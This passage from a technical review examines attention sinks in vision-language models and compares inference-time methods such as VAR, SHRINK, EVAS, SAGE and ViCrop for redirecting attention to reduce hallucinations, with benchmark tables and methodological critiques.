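The encoder can also produce weak features from a sharp image, as with the MMVP image pairs, which CLIP encodes almost identically. Wang and colleagues looked for this with the logit lens, which applies the decoder's output layer to a visual token's hidden state to find the closest word. When the model correctly mentioned a suitcase, the attended patches gave fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a mobile phone, the blurry patch it attended to did not give the phone's name. The information may still be present when the logit lens fails, because a hidden state can contain something without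 pointing towards a word for it. A classifier trained on the target's visual tokens is a better check. If the classifier cannot recover the answer but people can read it from the same pixels, the encoder is the likelier cause. If the classifier can recover it, the decoder had the information, and forcing attention onto those tokens is a fair test of whether misplaced attention caused the error.

Models can also answer from language habits. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines how knowledge of popular subjects lowers accuracy on objective tasks such as counting and identification. To test for this, one can remove or change the visual evidence and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a model says a fork is next to the knife when the photograph shows a cup there. If it gives the same answer to a photograph of the knife alone, or with no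 image at all, the habit is enough to explain the error. Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in the hallucinations that remained after masking. The logit lens gave the names of objects that were in the attended patches, but the model still named an object that was absent.

A model's own earlier text can have the same effect. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying* (2026) swaps the image for a similar one and tests whether the model notices when it claims to look again. On 800 pairs of images from mathematics and college-level tests, Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and ERNIE-VL mostly missed the swap, and accuracy fell by up to 60%. Reasoning versions were nearly three times as vulnerable as ordinary ones. When the user told the models to look again, they attended more to the visual tokens and went back to using the image, but their own reflective remarks had neither effect. So attention and reliance on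 earlier text can change together, and a test that swaps the image cannot separate their effects without also intervening on attention.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about whether attention explains a model's behaviour before these VLMs existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that used a single attention layer to classify text and answer questions. The learned weights often agreed poorly with other measures of how much each word mattered, such as the effect of a small change in its input. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace could also construct very different attention weights that barely changed the prediction. They concluded that a heat map over the words should not be presented as the reason for a prediction.

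Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that finding a second set of weights that gives the same answer does not show that the original weights played no part. Jain and Wallace had also constructed the alternatives separately for each input, which allowed far more freedom than a trained model has. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, then tested both sets of weights in a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original weights were more useful there than the weights from the imitating models, so they contained information about which words mattered.

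The same objection applies to the noise experiments. Qwen2.5-VL-7B can answer with noise in 30% of its heads, which shows that other computation can make up for them, but those heads may still have contributed to the original answers. Recurrent networks mix each word with its neighbours before attention, and image encoders do the same with patches, so a large weight on one position does not guarantee that the model used what a person sees there.

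Wiegreffe and Pinter also recommended first checking whether a task needs attention at all, by making the attention weights uniform. On some of the datasets in the dispute, this hardly lowered the score, so those datasets could not show whether the learned weights explained anything. For VLMs, the nearest equivalent is the test with noise in every head. In that test, LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 37 points on VMC-Bench and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost less than two, so the benchmark is usable for the first model but weak for the second. Xi and colleagues don't report the every-head result for POPE, where the noise results look most striking.

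## Taking attention away from sink tokens

If a model hardly uses what its sinks hold, moving their attention to the rest of the image might help. Redistribution methods do this without changing the model's parameters. Reported gains range from a fraction of a point to several points, but Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B answered no better when Zhang, Martin and colleagues forced the sinks' attention onto the image. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in which tokens and heads the methods take attention from.

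### Visual Attention Redistribution

Kang and colleagues proposed Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR) in the same study that named the visual attention sink. VAR edits the attention of every text token, including those the model has already generated, at every layer except the last. At each layer it marks every token whose sink score is at least 20, including text sinks such as the first token.

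VAR then chooses which heads to edit. It skips any head that gives the image less than 0.2 of its attention. For the others it computes the visual non-sink ratio, the part of the image attention that falls outside the sinks:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j \in V} \alpha_j}{\sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j}$$

Here $I$ is the set of all visual tokens and $V$ the set of visual tokens that are not sinks. VAR edits a head only if $r$ reaches a threshold $\rho$, which Kang and colleagues set to 0.5 for hallucination benchmarks, 0.8 for general ones and 0.9 for tests of fine visual detail such as MMVP. In those heads it takes a fraction $p = 0.6$ of the weight on every sink, text or visual, and shares it among the tokens in $V$ in proportion to the weight each already has. With $K$ as the set of all sinks,

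$$\Omega = p \sum_{j \in K} \alpha_j, \qquad \alpha'_j = \begin{cases} (1-p)\,\alpha_j & j \in K \\[4pt] \alpha_j + \Omega\,\dfrac{\alpha_j}{\sum_{m \in V}\alpha_m} & j \in V \end{cases}$$

Ordinary text tokens keep their weights, and the total stays at 1.

Suppose one head has the weights in the table below. The image receives 0.40 of the head's attention, of which 0.20 goes to non-sink patches, so the ratio is 0.5. This passes the threshold for hallucination benchmarks but not the two stricter ones. The sinks together receive 0.60, so the freed budget is 0.36, which the two non-sink patches split three to one.

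| Token | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| First token (text sink) | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Visual sink | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Patch A | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Patch B | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Other text | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both patches grow by a factor of 2.8, so VAR doesn't change which patch gets more of the head's attention. If patch A shows the cup and patch B the knife, a head that should have attended to the knife now attends to the cup with a weight of 0.42. VAR therefore depends on selecting heads that already attend to the right object. Kang and colleagues tested the selection in LLaVA-1.5-7B by blocking the selected heads' attention to the image. POPE scores fell more than when they blocked random heads, and stayed fairly stable when they blocked the heads VAR rejects. The selection also varies by word, with more heads selected for "Sub", the first piece of "Subway", than for "in", which the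 model can predict without the image.

Two thirds of the budget in the example came from the text sink, and visual sinks contribute even less at stricter thresholds. At $\rho = 0.8$ they hold at most a fifth of a selected head's image attention. Moving 60% of that to the other patches raises each patch's weight by at most 15%, and at $\rho = 0.9$ the limit is under 7%. Any larger increase has to come from the text sink. Despite its name, VAR mostly moves attention from text to image in heads that already attend to the right things, so its benefits are weak evidence that visual sinks were harmful.

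VAR probably also strengthens some sinks. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sink score should find mainly decoder sinks, so VAR would treat encoder sinks as ordinary patches and give them large shares of the budget because they already receive a lot of attention. This may do no harm if Luo and colleagues are right that encoder sinks summarise the image.

### VAR's results

VAR improved the scores of all six models on every benchmark in the study. The table shows some of the results, in percent. VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. The CHAIR column shows how many descriptions mention at least one object that isn't in the image, so lower is better.

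| Model | GQA | VizWiz | POPE accuracy | CHAIR | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 53.7 | 84.8 → 85.9 | 45.0 → 43.2 | 3.3 → 9.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.3 → 64.9 | 53.6 → 57.2 | 85.5 → 86.6 | 20.6 → 17.3 | 24.7 → 28.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B | 64.7 → 65.1 | 57.5 → 58.8 | 85.0 → 87.9 | 42.9 → 40.6 | 36.0 → 39.1 |
| VILA-13B | 63.3 → 63.6 | 60.6 → 64.2 | 83.6 → 85.4 | 31.0 → 29.7 | 23.1 → 28.6 |
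| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.5 → 64.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 52.1 → 55.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63.2 → 63.5 | 63.0 → 65.1 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 32.4 → 31.8 | 51.3 → 56.7 |

The gain on MMVP involves few questions, although it looks the most impressive. MMVP has 150 pairs of images, and a model scores only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 5 correct pairs to 14. Random guessing would get about 37, and a model that can't tell the two images apart and gives the same answer to both would get none. The edited model still does this most of the time.

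Elsewhere the gains are small, and on several tests they shrink as the base model improves. On GQA, the two plain LLaVA-1.5 models gained about 1.5 points, while the other four gained 0.2 to 0.4. Qwen2-VL-7B gained 0.1 points on each half of CV-Bench. VizWiz is an exception, with gains above 2 points even in the newer models.

I left the MMHal-Bench column out of the table, and its results are hard to believe. GPT-4 rates the answers to the benchmark's 96 questions. The average rating rose from about 2.4 to above 4 in all six models, but the share of hallucinated answers fell by at most 5.9 points, and by only 0.6 in two of the models. Both figures come from the same kind of judgment, so they should move together.

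Kang and colleagues chose the thresholds on a random tenth of the questions from MME, TextVQA, POPE, CHAIR and CV-Bench, then scored the model on all the questions, including that tenth. They did not use GQA or MMVP for tuning, so the gains on those two benchmarks are more reliable. VAR improved on the unedited model at any $\rho$ of 0.5 or more, but the best value differed by type of task, so using a single value for mixed questions is a compromise.

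VAR can also be used with visual contrastive decoding, which runs the model a second time on a distorted image and favours words that only the clear image supports. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, contrastive decoding alone raised the GQA score from 62.0 to 66.2, and adding VAR raised it to 67.1. Zhang, Quan and colleagues report a GQA score of 61.6 for contrastive decoding in the same model, below their baseline of 62.0. The two groups' results for contrastive decoding differ by 4.6 points, three times VAR's gain on GQA, so a gain of a point or two is only meaningful within one group's set-up.

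### Why editing every head breaks the model

Kang and colleagues took VAR apart on LLaVA-1.5-7B, first by editing all the heads and then by changing where the budget went.

| Edit | POPE accuracy | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 1,495.5 | 31.1 |
| Every head, budget to the image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Selected heads, budget to the image | 85.9 | 1,513.8 | 33.7 |
| Selected heads, budget to image and text | 85.3 | 1,503.9 | 33.5 |
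| Selected heads, budget to text | 70.0 | 1,497.3 | 26.7 |

When VAR edited every head, the model could no longer produce an answer. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the many heads whose functions are unrelated to the image. Moving attention off the text sink can do severe damage. For example, a head with nothing to contribute to the current word might put 0.95 of its attention on the first token, 0.04 on other text and 0.01 on the image. The first token's value is close to zero, so the head writes almost nothing. VAR would move 0.57 from the first token to the visual tokens, raising their weight from 0.01 to 0.58. The head would then write a large vector made of patches it had given almost no attention, and the same would happen in many heads at once.

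Zhang, Martin and colleagues edited every head, but they took attention only from visual sinks, not from the text sink, and most answers stayed the same. This suggests that emptying the text sink broke LLaVA, though they also used different models and edited only while the model read the prompt.

The ablation changes which tokens receive the attention budget, but every run takes that budget from the same sources. Running VAR once with attention taken only from visual sinks and once with attention taken only from text sinks would show which source produces the gains.

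### SHRINK, which edits every key

Taking attention from a sink can't change how the other tokens rank against each other. The ratio of two softmax weights depends only on the two tokens' own scores $z$:

$$\frac{a_j}{a_i} = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_i}} = e^{z_j - z_i}$$

Lowering the sink's score before the softmax doesn't change the ratio between any two other tokens' weights, because the sink's score appears only in the denominator they share. If the sink's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.3, every other token's weight grows by the same factor, 1.75, whether the token is a patch of the knife or of bare tabletop.

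Zhu and colleagues designed SHRINK to change these ratios. It reduces the component along the sink-key direction $u$, which they had found to raise or lower a token's attention, in all the keys the model can attend to, including those of the sink and of generated words:

$$k'_j = k_j - \beta\,(k_j^\top u)\,u, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

The values stay as they were. For a query $q$, with $c$ the positive scaling constant in the attention score, the ratio between two tokens changes by

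$$\Delta \log \frac{a_j}{a_i} = -\beta\, c\,(q^\top u)\,\big((k_j - k_i)^\top u\big)$$

Suppose $c\,q^\top u$ is 2, a tabletop patch has a component of 0.5 along $u$ and a patch of the knife has −0.5, and their scores are otherwise equal. The component adds 1 to the tabletop's score and subtracts 1 from the knife's, so the tabletop gets $e^2$, or 7.4 times, as much attention. With $\beta = 0.3$ the advantage falls to $e^{1.4}$, or 4.1 times. If the signs were reversed, the edit would reduce the knife's advantage by the same amount. SHRINK doesn't use the target's location. It relies on the sink direction carrying little information about the question, so that reducing its contribution makes the score a better guide to the target.

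The edit applies only in heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image, or at least 20% to the question and answer options. It starts with the first generated word. A short calibration run without labels determines the sink's position and which layers to edit.

Zhu and colleagues tested it on nine benchmarks. Five are general tests, such as POPE and MMStar, and four ask about spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points. The last two columns compare editing all keys with editing only the sink's key on the five general tests.

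| Model | Unedited | SHRINK | Gain | Gain, spatial tests | Gain, general tests | General tests, sink key only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 49.9 | 55.0 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 60.4 | 63.1 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 | 62.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.9 | 75.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | about the same |

Weaker models gained more from SHRINK, but LLaVA-OneVision-7B's unedited scores are suspiciously low. It scored 61.2% on POPE, where Xi and colleagues measured 86.2% for the same model. On VSR, a set of true-or-false statements about spatial relations, it scored 42.6%, which is worse than guessing. The set-up explains at least part of this. Zhu and colleagues shrank the images to 384 by 384 pixels, sampled the model's words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one, and counted every unfinished or ambiguous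 answer as wrong. Some of the 5.1-point gain may therefore come from SHRINK helping the model finish its answers clearly, not from better use of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had a normal unedited POPE score of 86.3%, gained 0.2 points on that benchmark.

Other checks support the method. Without random sampling, the gains on the general tests were almost the same, at 3.7 points for LLaVA-OneVision and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In a separate run on those two models, shrinking the sink-key direction raised scores by 4.6 and 3.6 points, while shrinking random directions changed them by less than a point. Shrinking the direction along which the keys vary most lowered scores by 11.1 and 5.0 points. Using a single strength of 0.3 for all models and benchmarks still gave gains of 3.9, 3.1, 0.7 and 0.5 points, in the order of the table.

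Increased attention to the image does not explain the accuracy gains, because the image gained more attention in Gemma-3-4B than in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but accuracy improved less. Only 46% to 58% of the attention that left the sink went to the image, the question and the answer options. The rest went to the fixed parts of the prompt and to the model's own earlier words. All the tests had a fixed set of answers to choose from, so they don't measure the effect on descriptions or other long text.

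### Spreading attention in the shallow layers

EVAS, the method proposed in *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2025), strengthens visual sinks in the decoder's first layers. This doesn't conflict with VAR, because the paper uses "sink" for something much weaker. A patch counts as a sink if its average attention weight, over the tokens from the start of the image onwards, exceeds a threshold of 0.0015 or 0.002. In a sequence of 650 tokens, uniform attention would give every token 0.0015, so a patch qualifies with roughly an even share. A head has dense sinks if at least 15% of LLaVA's 576 patches, or 87 of them, qualify. A head with all its attention on five background patches would reach only 0.9%, so the dense heads that EVAS favours are those that spread their attention over much of the image.

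EVAS counts the qualifying patches in each head of one layer, finds the head with the most, and copies its attention weights to the layer's other 31 heads. Each head still multiplies those weights by its own values, so the heads' outputs still differ. The idea came from LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs, where fewer shallow heads were dense when the model wrote a hallucinated word than when it wrote a correct one. Word position could produce the same pattern, because hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a description.

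The study also reran VAR, so the results can be compared on the same set-up. The model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, recall is the percentage of objects in the picture that the description mentions, and length is the study's measure of description length.

| Method | POPE accuracy | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | Mentioned objects that are absent (%) | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 102.2 |
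| VAR | 86.5 | 52.4 | 14.5 | 79.1 | 113.0 |
| EVAS | 86.0 | 36.4 | 9.9 | 75.2 | 97.7 |

VAR did better on POPE here than in its own paper, but slightly more of its descriptions contained a false object. The descriptions were longer and mentioned more of the real objects, so they had more chances to include at least one mistake. EVAS cut both kinds of hallucination by about a third without losing recall, so the drop doesn't come from describing less.

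The EVAS figures are the best of 18 settings, which Zhang, Quan and colleagues compared on the same two benchmarks. With the other settings in layers 1 and 2, 39.4% to 44.4% of descriptions mentioned an absent object, still well below 51.0%. With layer 3, 46.8% to 49.8% did. The benefit also varied a lot across nine models, with the share falling by 1.0 to 13.4 points. For Qwen2-VL, which started at 25.0%, it fell by 1.9. POPE scores rose by 0.4 to 1.4 points, and LLaVA-1.5-7B gained only 0.3 on GQA.

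EVAS gives 32 heads the same attention map. This crude edit probably does little harm because the first layers contribute little to locating objects. The best localisation heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B are in layer 14, and EVAS does not change them.

### Thinning out the sink heads

In *RAR*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2026) start from a different symptom, that the middle layers of a VLM's decoder often give better answers than its last ones. They attribute this to "re-sinking", in which heads that could attend to relevant parts of the image turn into sink heads during training and attend to empty background. They say this happens because text dominates the training signal and leaves the attention weights with sparse gradients (the signals that adjust a network during training).

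Softmax could trap a head's attention on a sink token. The gradient that reaches a token's score through its own weight $\alpha$ is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.16 for a patch with a weight of 0.2 but only about 0.001 for one with a weight of 0.001. Once nearly all of a head's attention is on a sink, training can hardly raise the score of a relevant patch.

RAR, their remedy, adds no parameters. It keeps all the vision heads, which concentrate on meaningful regions, removes some of the sink heads, and retains one shared head to preserve the global context. Kan and colleagues report substantial gains over 20 benchmarks, including visual grounding, reading text and hallucination, and better results than supervised fine-tuning. Inference was 10.3% faster, as expected with fewer heads. VAR edits the vision heads and leaves the sink-heavy ones as they are, whereas RAR does the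 reverse, so in principle the two could be combined.

Other recent work replaces fixed rules with finer control. *RAVE* (2026) adds a lightweight gate to standard attention that adjusts the weights between pairs of tokens according to context. Choi and colleagues' gate sets the balance between sinks and other patches for each input. *LASER* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines sink suppression with a method for preserving attention to the image during long answers.

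### Why forced attention left newer models unchanged

Two differences between the edits help reconcile the flat result in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B with VAR's gains. Zhang, Martin and colleagues followed VAR's sharing rule, but they moved only the attention on visual sinks and didn't use VAR's non-sink ratio to choose heads. VAR would have taken most of the attention it redistributes from the text sink, and it would have rejected heads that attend to little except sinks. Even the narrower version that Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested, limited to heads that attend mostly to the image, can include such heads, and multiplying their remaining attention mostly magnifies noise.

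V* also has only 191 questions, so each is worth about half a point. Most of VAR's gains in Qwen2-VL-7B, the model in its study most closely related to these, were under a point, which is fewer than two questions on V*. A flat score on V* rules out sinks as the cause of a large share of these models' errors, but it can't rule out gains as small as VAR's.

Still, across studies, LLaVA-1.5 and models with weak baselines generally improve the most, and stronger models gain less from the same edit, whether it is VAR or SHRINK. The most likely explanation is that newer models already extract most of the visual information that redistribution would supply. No one has yet tested this directly by running VAR in its original form on Qwen3-VL-8B with enough questions to detect a half-point gain.

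### Choosing a method

If the answers are fine and only the heat map is wrong, the key edit that sends attention back to the text sink can run in a separate pass that only produces the map, leaving the answers unchanged. This works better than deleting the brightest tokens from the map. Zhang, Martin and colleagues compared the two on 100 V* images by measuring how often the most-attended visual token fell inside the target box, averaged over the upper half of the layers.

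| Model | Raw map (%) | Tokens above 100× uniform deleted (%) | Key edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0 | 17 | 39 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0 | 18 | 66 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| InternVL3-8B (hardly any sinks) | 62 | 50 | 61 |

Deleting the tokens above a cut-off leaves the weaker sinks in place, and lowering the cut-off to catch them also removes patches of the target. In InternVL3-8B, most tokens above the cut-off were on the target, so deleting them made a good attention map worse.

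The choice of method for reducing wrong answers depends on the model and the task. VAR suits LLaVA-1.5 and other models of its generation on short questions. It requires the model's sink dimensions, access to the attention weights, and a threshold for the type of task. For spatial questions with a fixed set of answers, SHRINK is better supported, at least in models of 3B to 7B, and a strength of 0.3 is a reasonable starting point without tuning. EVAS is the best candidate for image descriptions, particularly in LLaVA and InternVL models of the same generation, where its effect on CHAIR is much larger than VAR's. RAR is attractive when speed also matters.

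None of these methods is a safe default for Gemma-4, whose heads do pass on information from the visual sinks. SHRINK would make no edit in most of Gemma-4's layers, because it skips the edit wherever attention can't reach the text sink.

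## Pointing the model at the relevant region

Redistribution keeps the non-sink patches in the same order of attention within each head. Changing that order deliberately requires first choosing a region, which can then be used for steering or cropping. Steering adds a bias to the decoder's attention scores so that the region's visual tokens receive more weight. Cropping cuts the region out of the photograph and gives it to the model as a second image. Steering can use only the information already in the visual tokens, whereas cropping runs the region through the encoder again.

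### SAGE: a bias on the attention scores

Song and Yoo's steering method, SAGE (Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis), first uses a separate image model to score every patch of the photograph. They tried three models for this step. CLIP compares each patch with the text of the question, while a standard vision transformer (ViT) and DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, score each patch by how much attention it gets from the CLS token. SAGE then fits the scores to the VLM's grid of visual tokens and keeps the highest-scoring tokens as a mask, $M$.

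In a chosen decoder layer, SAGE adds 5 to the attention score of every visual token inside the mask and subtracts 2 from every visual token outside it. It does this before the softmax, in all heads, and leaves the scores of text tokens alone. For a token $i$ inside the mask and a token $j$ outside it, the softmax denominators cancel:

$$\frac{\alpha'_i}{\alpha'_j} = \frac{e^{z_i + 5}}{e^{z_j - 2}} = e^{7}\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_j}} \approx 1{,}097\,\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}$$

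If, before the bonus, a sink outside the mask has 100 times the weight of a knife patch inside the mask, the knife patch has 11 times the weight of the sink afterward. Sinks inside the mask get the bonus too.

The edit also moves attention from text to image. The bonus multiplies the softmax numerators inside the mask by $e^5$, or 148, and the penalty multiplies those outside by 0.14, while the numerators of text tokens stay the same. If a head gives 80% of its attention to text, 2% to the knife and 18% to the rest of the image, masking the knife changes these shares to 21%, 78% and 0.6%. Most of the knife's gain comes from the text, including the text sink. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) adds a similar bias for chosen objects in a road scene, but caps its size and protects the first positions in the sequence, where text sinks usually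 form.

A second method from 2026 is called SAGE. In *SAGE: Sink-Aware Grounded Decoding for Multimodal Hallucination Mitigation*, Shukla and Kira (2026) use "sink" to mean punctuation and conjunctions in generated text. At each of these tokens, their method compares the model's attention map with a gradient-based map for the objects just mentioned, then sharpens or broadens attention depending on how well the maps agree. Their main results are on CHAIR, whereas Song and Yoo's are on question answering, so a score labeled only "SAGE" is ambiguous without the authors' names.

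### The fixed-layer test

Song and Yoo's largest reported gains are upper bounds because they used each benchmark's answers to choose the best layer for it. In a fairer test, they chose layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B in advance, because attention there depended most on the question, and used it for every benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the last column showing results when the mask is replaced with the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens.

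| Benchmark | Unedited | SAGE, layer 24 | Random mask, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 44.0 | 54.6 | 43.1 |
| GQA | 57.1 | 62.3 | 57.0 |
| POPE | 72.7 | 73.1 | 72.1 |
| ScienceQA | 68.1 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| MMVP, image pairs | 35.6 | 35.7 | 35.2 |

The gain disappears when the mask is random, so it depends on which tokens the mask selects. The control is imperfect because random tokens are scattered across the image, while the patches of an object or a sign are usually adjacent. A random block with the same shape as the original mask would be a better control.

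The unedited scores are low for this model. Kang and colleagues measured 62.0 on GQA, almost the same as the score here after steering, and Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues measured 47.8 on TextVQA. Part of the gain from steering may therefore make up for performance the set-up lost. Visual contrastive decoding, which does no steering, reached 50.8 on TextVQA and 59.5 on GQA in the same set-up. Its gain on TextVQA was more than half the gain from steering.

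The effect is also smaller in other models. Song and Yoo repeated the test with one fixed layer in each of four model families and found gains of 1.6 points on TextVQA, 2.6 on GQA and 6.7 on MMVP pairs. Qwen2-VL-7B gained at most 0.2 points on TextVQA, from a baseline of 81.3, even with the best layer chosen for each mask.

### Strength and depth

Steering works only when it is moderate. Song and Yoo varied the bonus and penalty on MMVP while holding the mask and layer fixed. The multiplier is the factor by which the edit changes the odds of a token inside the mask relative to one outside it.

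| Bonus inside | Penalty outside | Multiplier | MMVP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 61.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 54.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 148 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 55 | 61.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 1,097 | 63.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 22,000 | 59.4 |
| 9 | 4 | 442,000 | 55.9 |

The default setting gains 1.5 points, or about four questions, but four of the other five settings do worse than no edit. The size of the multiplier alone doesn't predict the result, since the smallest one lowers the score the most. The penalty on its own moves attention from the image to the text, which may explain that drop.

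Editing attention in the earliest layers sharply reduces accuracy. On TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 scored 12.1% with SAGE applied to layers 0 and 2, 7.1% with layers 0, 2 and 4, and 1.1% with layers 1, 2 and 3. It scored about 62% when SAGE was applied to two middle or late layers. SAGE's bias affects every token that attends to the image, including the visual tokens, so an early edit probably corrupts representations that all later layers need. *GazeVLM* (2026) avoids part of this problem by biasing only the attention from text to image, and it uses the bias only during training.

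Steering late layers worked as well as steering middle ones, with pairs of late layers averaging 62.4% and pairs of middle layers 62.0%. This is odd if the decoder matches the question to the image in its middle layers. Steering a late layer may focus the answer token's attention on the region inside the mask one last time, whatever the earlier layers did.

### Two masks that ignore the question

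CLIP's mask depends on the question, but the ViT and DINOv3 masks are the same for every question about a photograph. CLIP had no clear advantage over the other two, as it should have if SAGE worked by pointing the decoder at the evidence for the question. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, TextVQA accuracy rose from 55.5% to 61.9% with CLIP, 61.9% with ViT and 61.5% with DINOv3. GQA accuracy rose from 61.7% to about 62.6% with CLIP and DINOv3, and to 65.5% with ViT.

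Song and Yoo conclude that the mask need not depend on the question. A less favourable reading is that SAGE mostly emphasises whatever stands out in the picture and suppresses the background, which helps when people ask about the prominent thing, as they often do. In the photograph of the table, a ViT mask would probably cover the knife and the cup, which would help with "What is next to the knife?" but not "What colour is the wall?". The random mask doesn't distinguish between the two readings, because random tokens are neither relevant nor prominent. A better test would be a CLIP mask made from a different question about the same picture. If most of the gain remained, the question would have contributed little.

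The size of the gains supports the same conclusion. Fan and colleagues raised attention inside the true target box in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and GQA accuracy rose by about 1.3 points. SAGE's approximate masks added 5.2 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The models and set-ups differ, but better localisation can't explain why an approximate mask helped more than a correct one.

### Steering through random heads

SAGE biases every head, while other methods steer only heads that seem to locate objects. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested whether the choice of heads matters in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each test image was a two-by-two grid of photographs, with one answer option for each photograph. They chose 100 heads and forced nearly all of those heads' image attention onto one photograph. They then measured how much more probable the correct answer was when they steered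 towards the correct photograph than towards a wrong one.

One study selected heads in 12 ways, including the methods of two earlier papers, and none of the resulting sets steered the model better than random heads from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparing against only one random set, as both earlier papers did, is close to worthless.

Blocking heads from attending to the image gave a different result. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked their chosen sets of heads, the probability of the correct answer fell by about 0.12 for two of the sets, while blocking random sets made almost no difference. They had found those two sets by measuring attention from the words of a request such as "Find the truck." Steering can therefore work through heads that the model doesn't normally need, so a successful edit is poor evidence of how the unedited model finds an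 object.

### Cropping where the model's own attention points

Adding a crop of the relevant region to the input helps LLaVA-1.5-7B most when that region is small. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues grouped TextVQA questions by the share of the image that the answer's bounding box covers. The model answered 50.7% correctly when the box covered at least 5% of the image and 39.4% when it covered less than 0.5%. When they added a crop around the ground-truth box, accuracy rose to 70.0% on the small targets and 57.0% on the large ones. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, also improved on small targets, from 65.8% to 75.6%.

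Their automatic method, ViCrop, replaces the true box with one found from the model's attention. It has four steps:

1. Divide the attention map for the question by the map for a neutral prompt.
2. Slide square windows of several sizes over the map, from one to two times the model's input resolution, and find the best position for each size.
3. Choose the size whose total exceeds the totals at neighbouring positions by the most. If a window is far too large or too small for the target, moving it slightly hardly changes its total.
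4. Cut that window from the photograph, resize it to the model's input resolution, and append its visual tokens to those of the whole image.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA and from 42.4% to 62.3% on V*, but by only 0.5 points on GQA, where most objects are large. For V*, the method used an extra stage that splits the photograph into blocks, computes a map for each block and joins the maps. This helps because an object that disappears when the software shrinks the photograph can't attract attention. Without the extra stage, V* accuracy was 47.6%, so about three quarters of the gain came from the more detailed map.

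Choosing crops with an outside model (CLIP, the object detector YOLO or the segmentation model SAM) helped less, raising TextVQA accuracy to between 48.6% and 49.4%. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) found a similar weakness in CLIP when training a model to request crops. Averaged over four benchmarks, InternVL2.5-8B scored 4.7 points higher when trained to choose the crop that most improved the answer than when trained to choose the crop most related to the question.

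A useful crop covers the relevant region and keeps any surroundings the question depends on. In *Look Where It Counts* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 70.4% of questions about objects' attributes without a crop, 71.4% with a random crop, 68.7% with a centre crop and 85.2% with a crop selected by the paper's method. On questions about relative position, accuracy was 80.3% with the selected crop but only 72.4% with a crop to the ground-truth box. A tight crop around an object leaves out its neighbours, so it can't help the model tell what lies next to it. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues also found relation and counting questions hard to improve, because their method, ViCrop, can enlarge only one region.

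*Look Twice* (2026) removes tokens with a high sink score from the attention map, computes the centre and spread of the remaining attention, and marks that area in the image for a second run. This directs the model to the region without enlarging it.

### The re-look, step by step

ViCrop adds its crop before the model begins to answer. Zhang, Martin and colleagues instead insert a crop during the reasoning, at the first point where the model is uncertain. They call this a re-look, and it requires no training.

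The model first processes the prompt in a separate pass, with the key edit applied, only to produce an attention map. The map averages the question's attention over two layers near the middle of the decoder (layers 18 and 21 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B). In Gemma-4, where the key edit largely fails, the map instead uses two full-attention layers with unedited keys.

Second, the method slides a window one third the width and height of the token grid over the map and keeps the position with the most attention. It then converts the window to pixels and adds a 20-pixel margin on each side.

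Third, the model starts to reason, and at every step the method computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary. Two equally likely words give an entropy of 0.69 and three give 1.10. Once the model has written at least 32 tokens of reasoning, the method waits for the first step where the entropy exceeds 1, which means that roughly three candidates are still plausible. In the table example, the model might have written "The object beside the knife is a" and be undecided between "cup", "bowl" and "jar".

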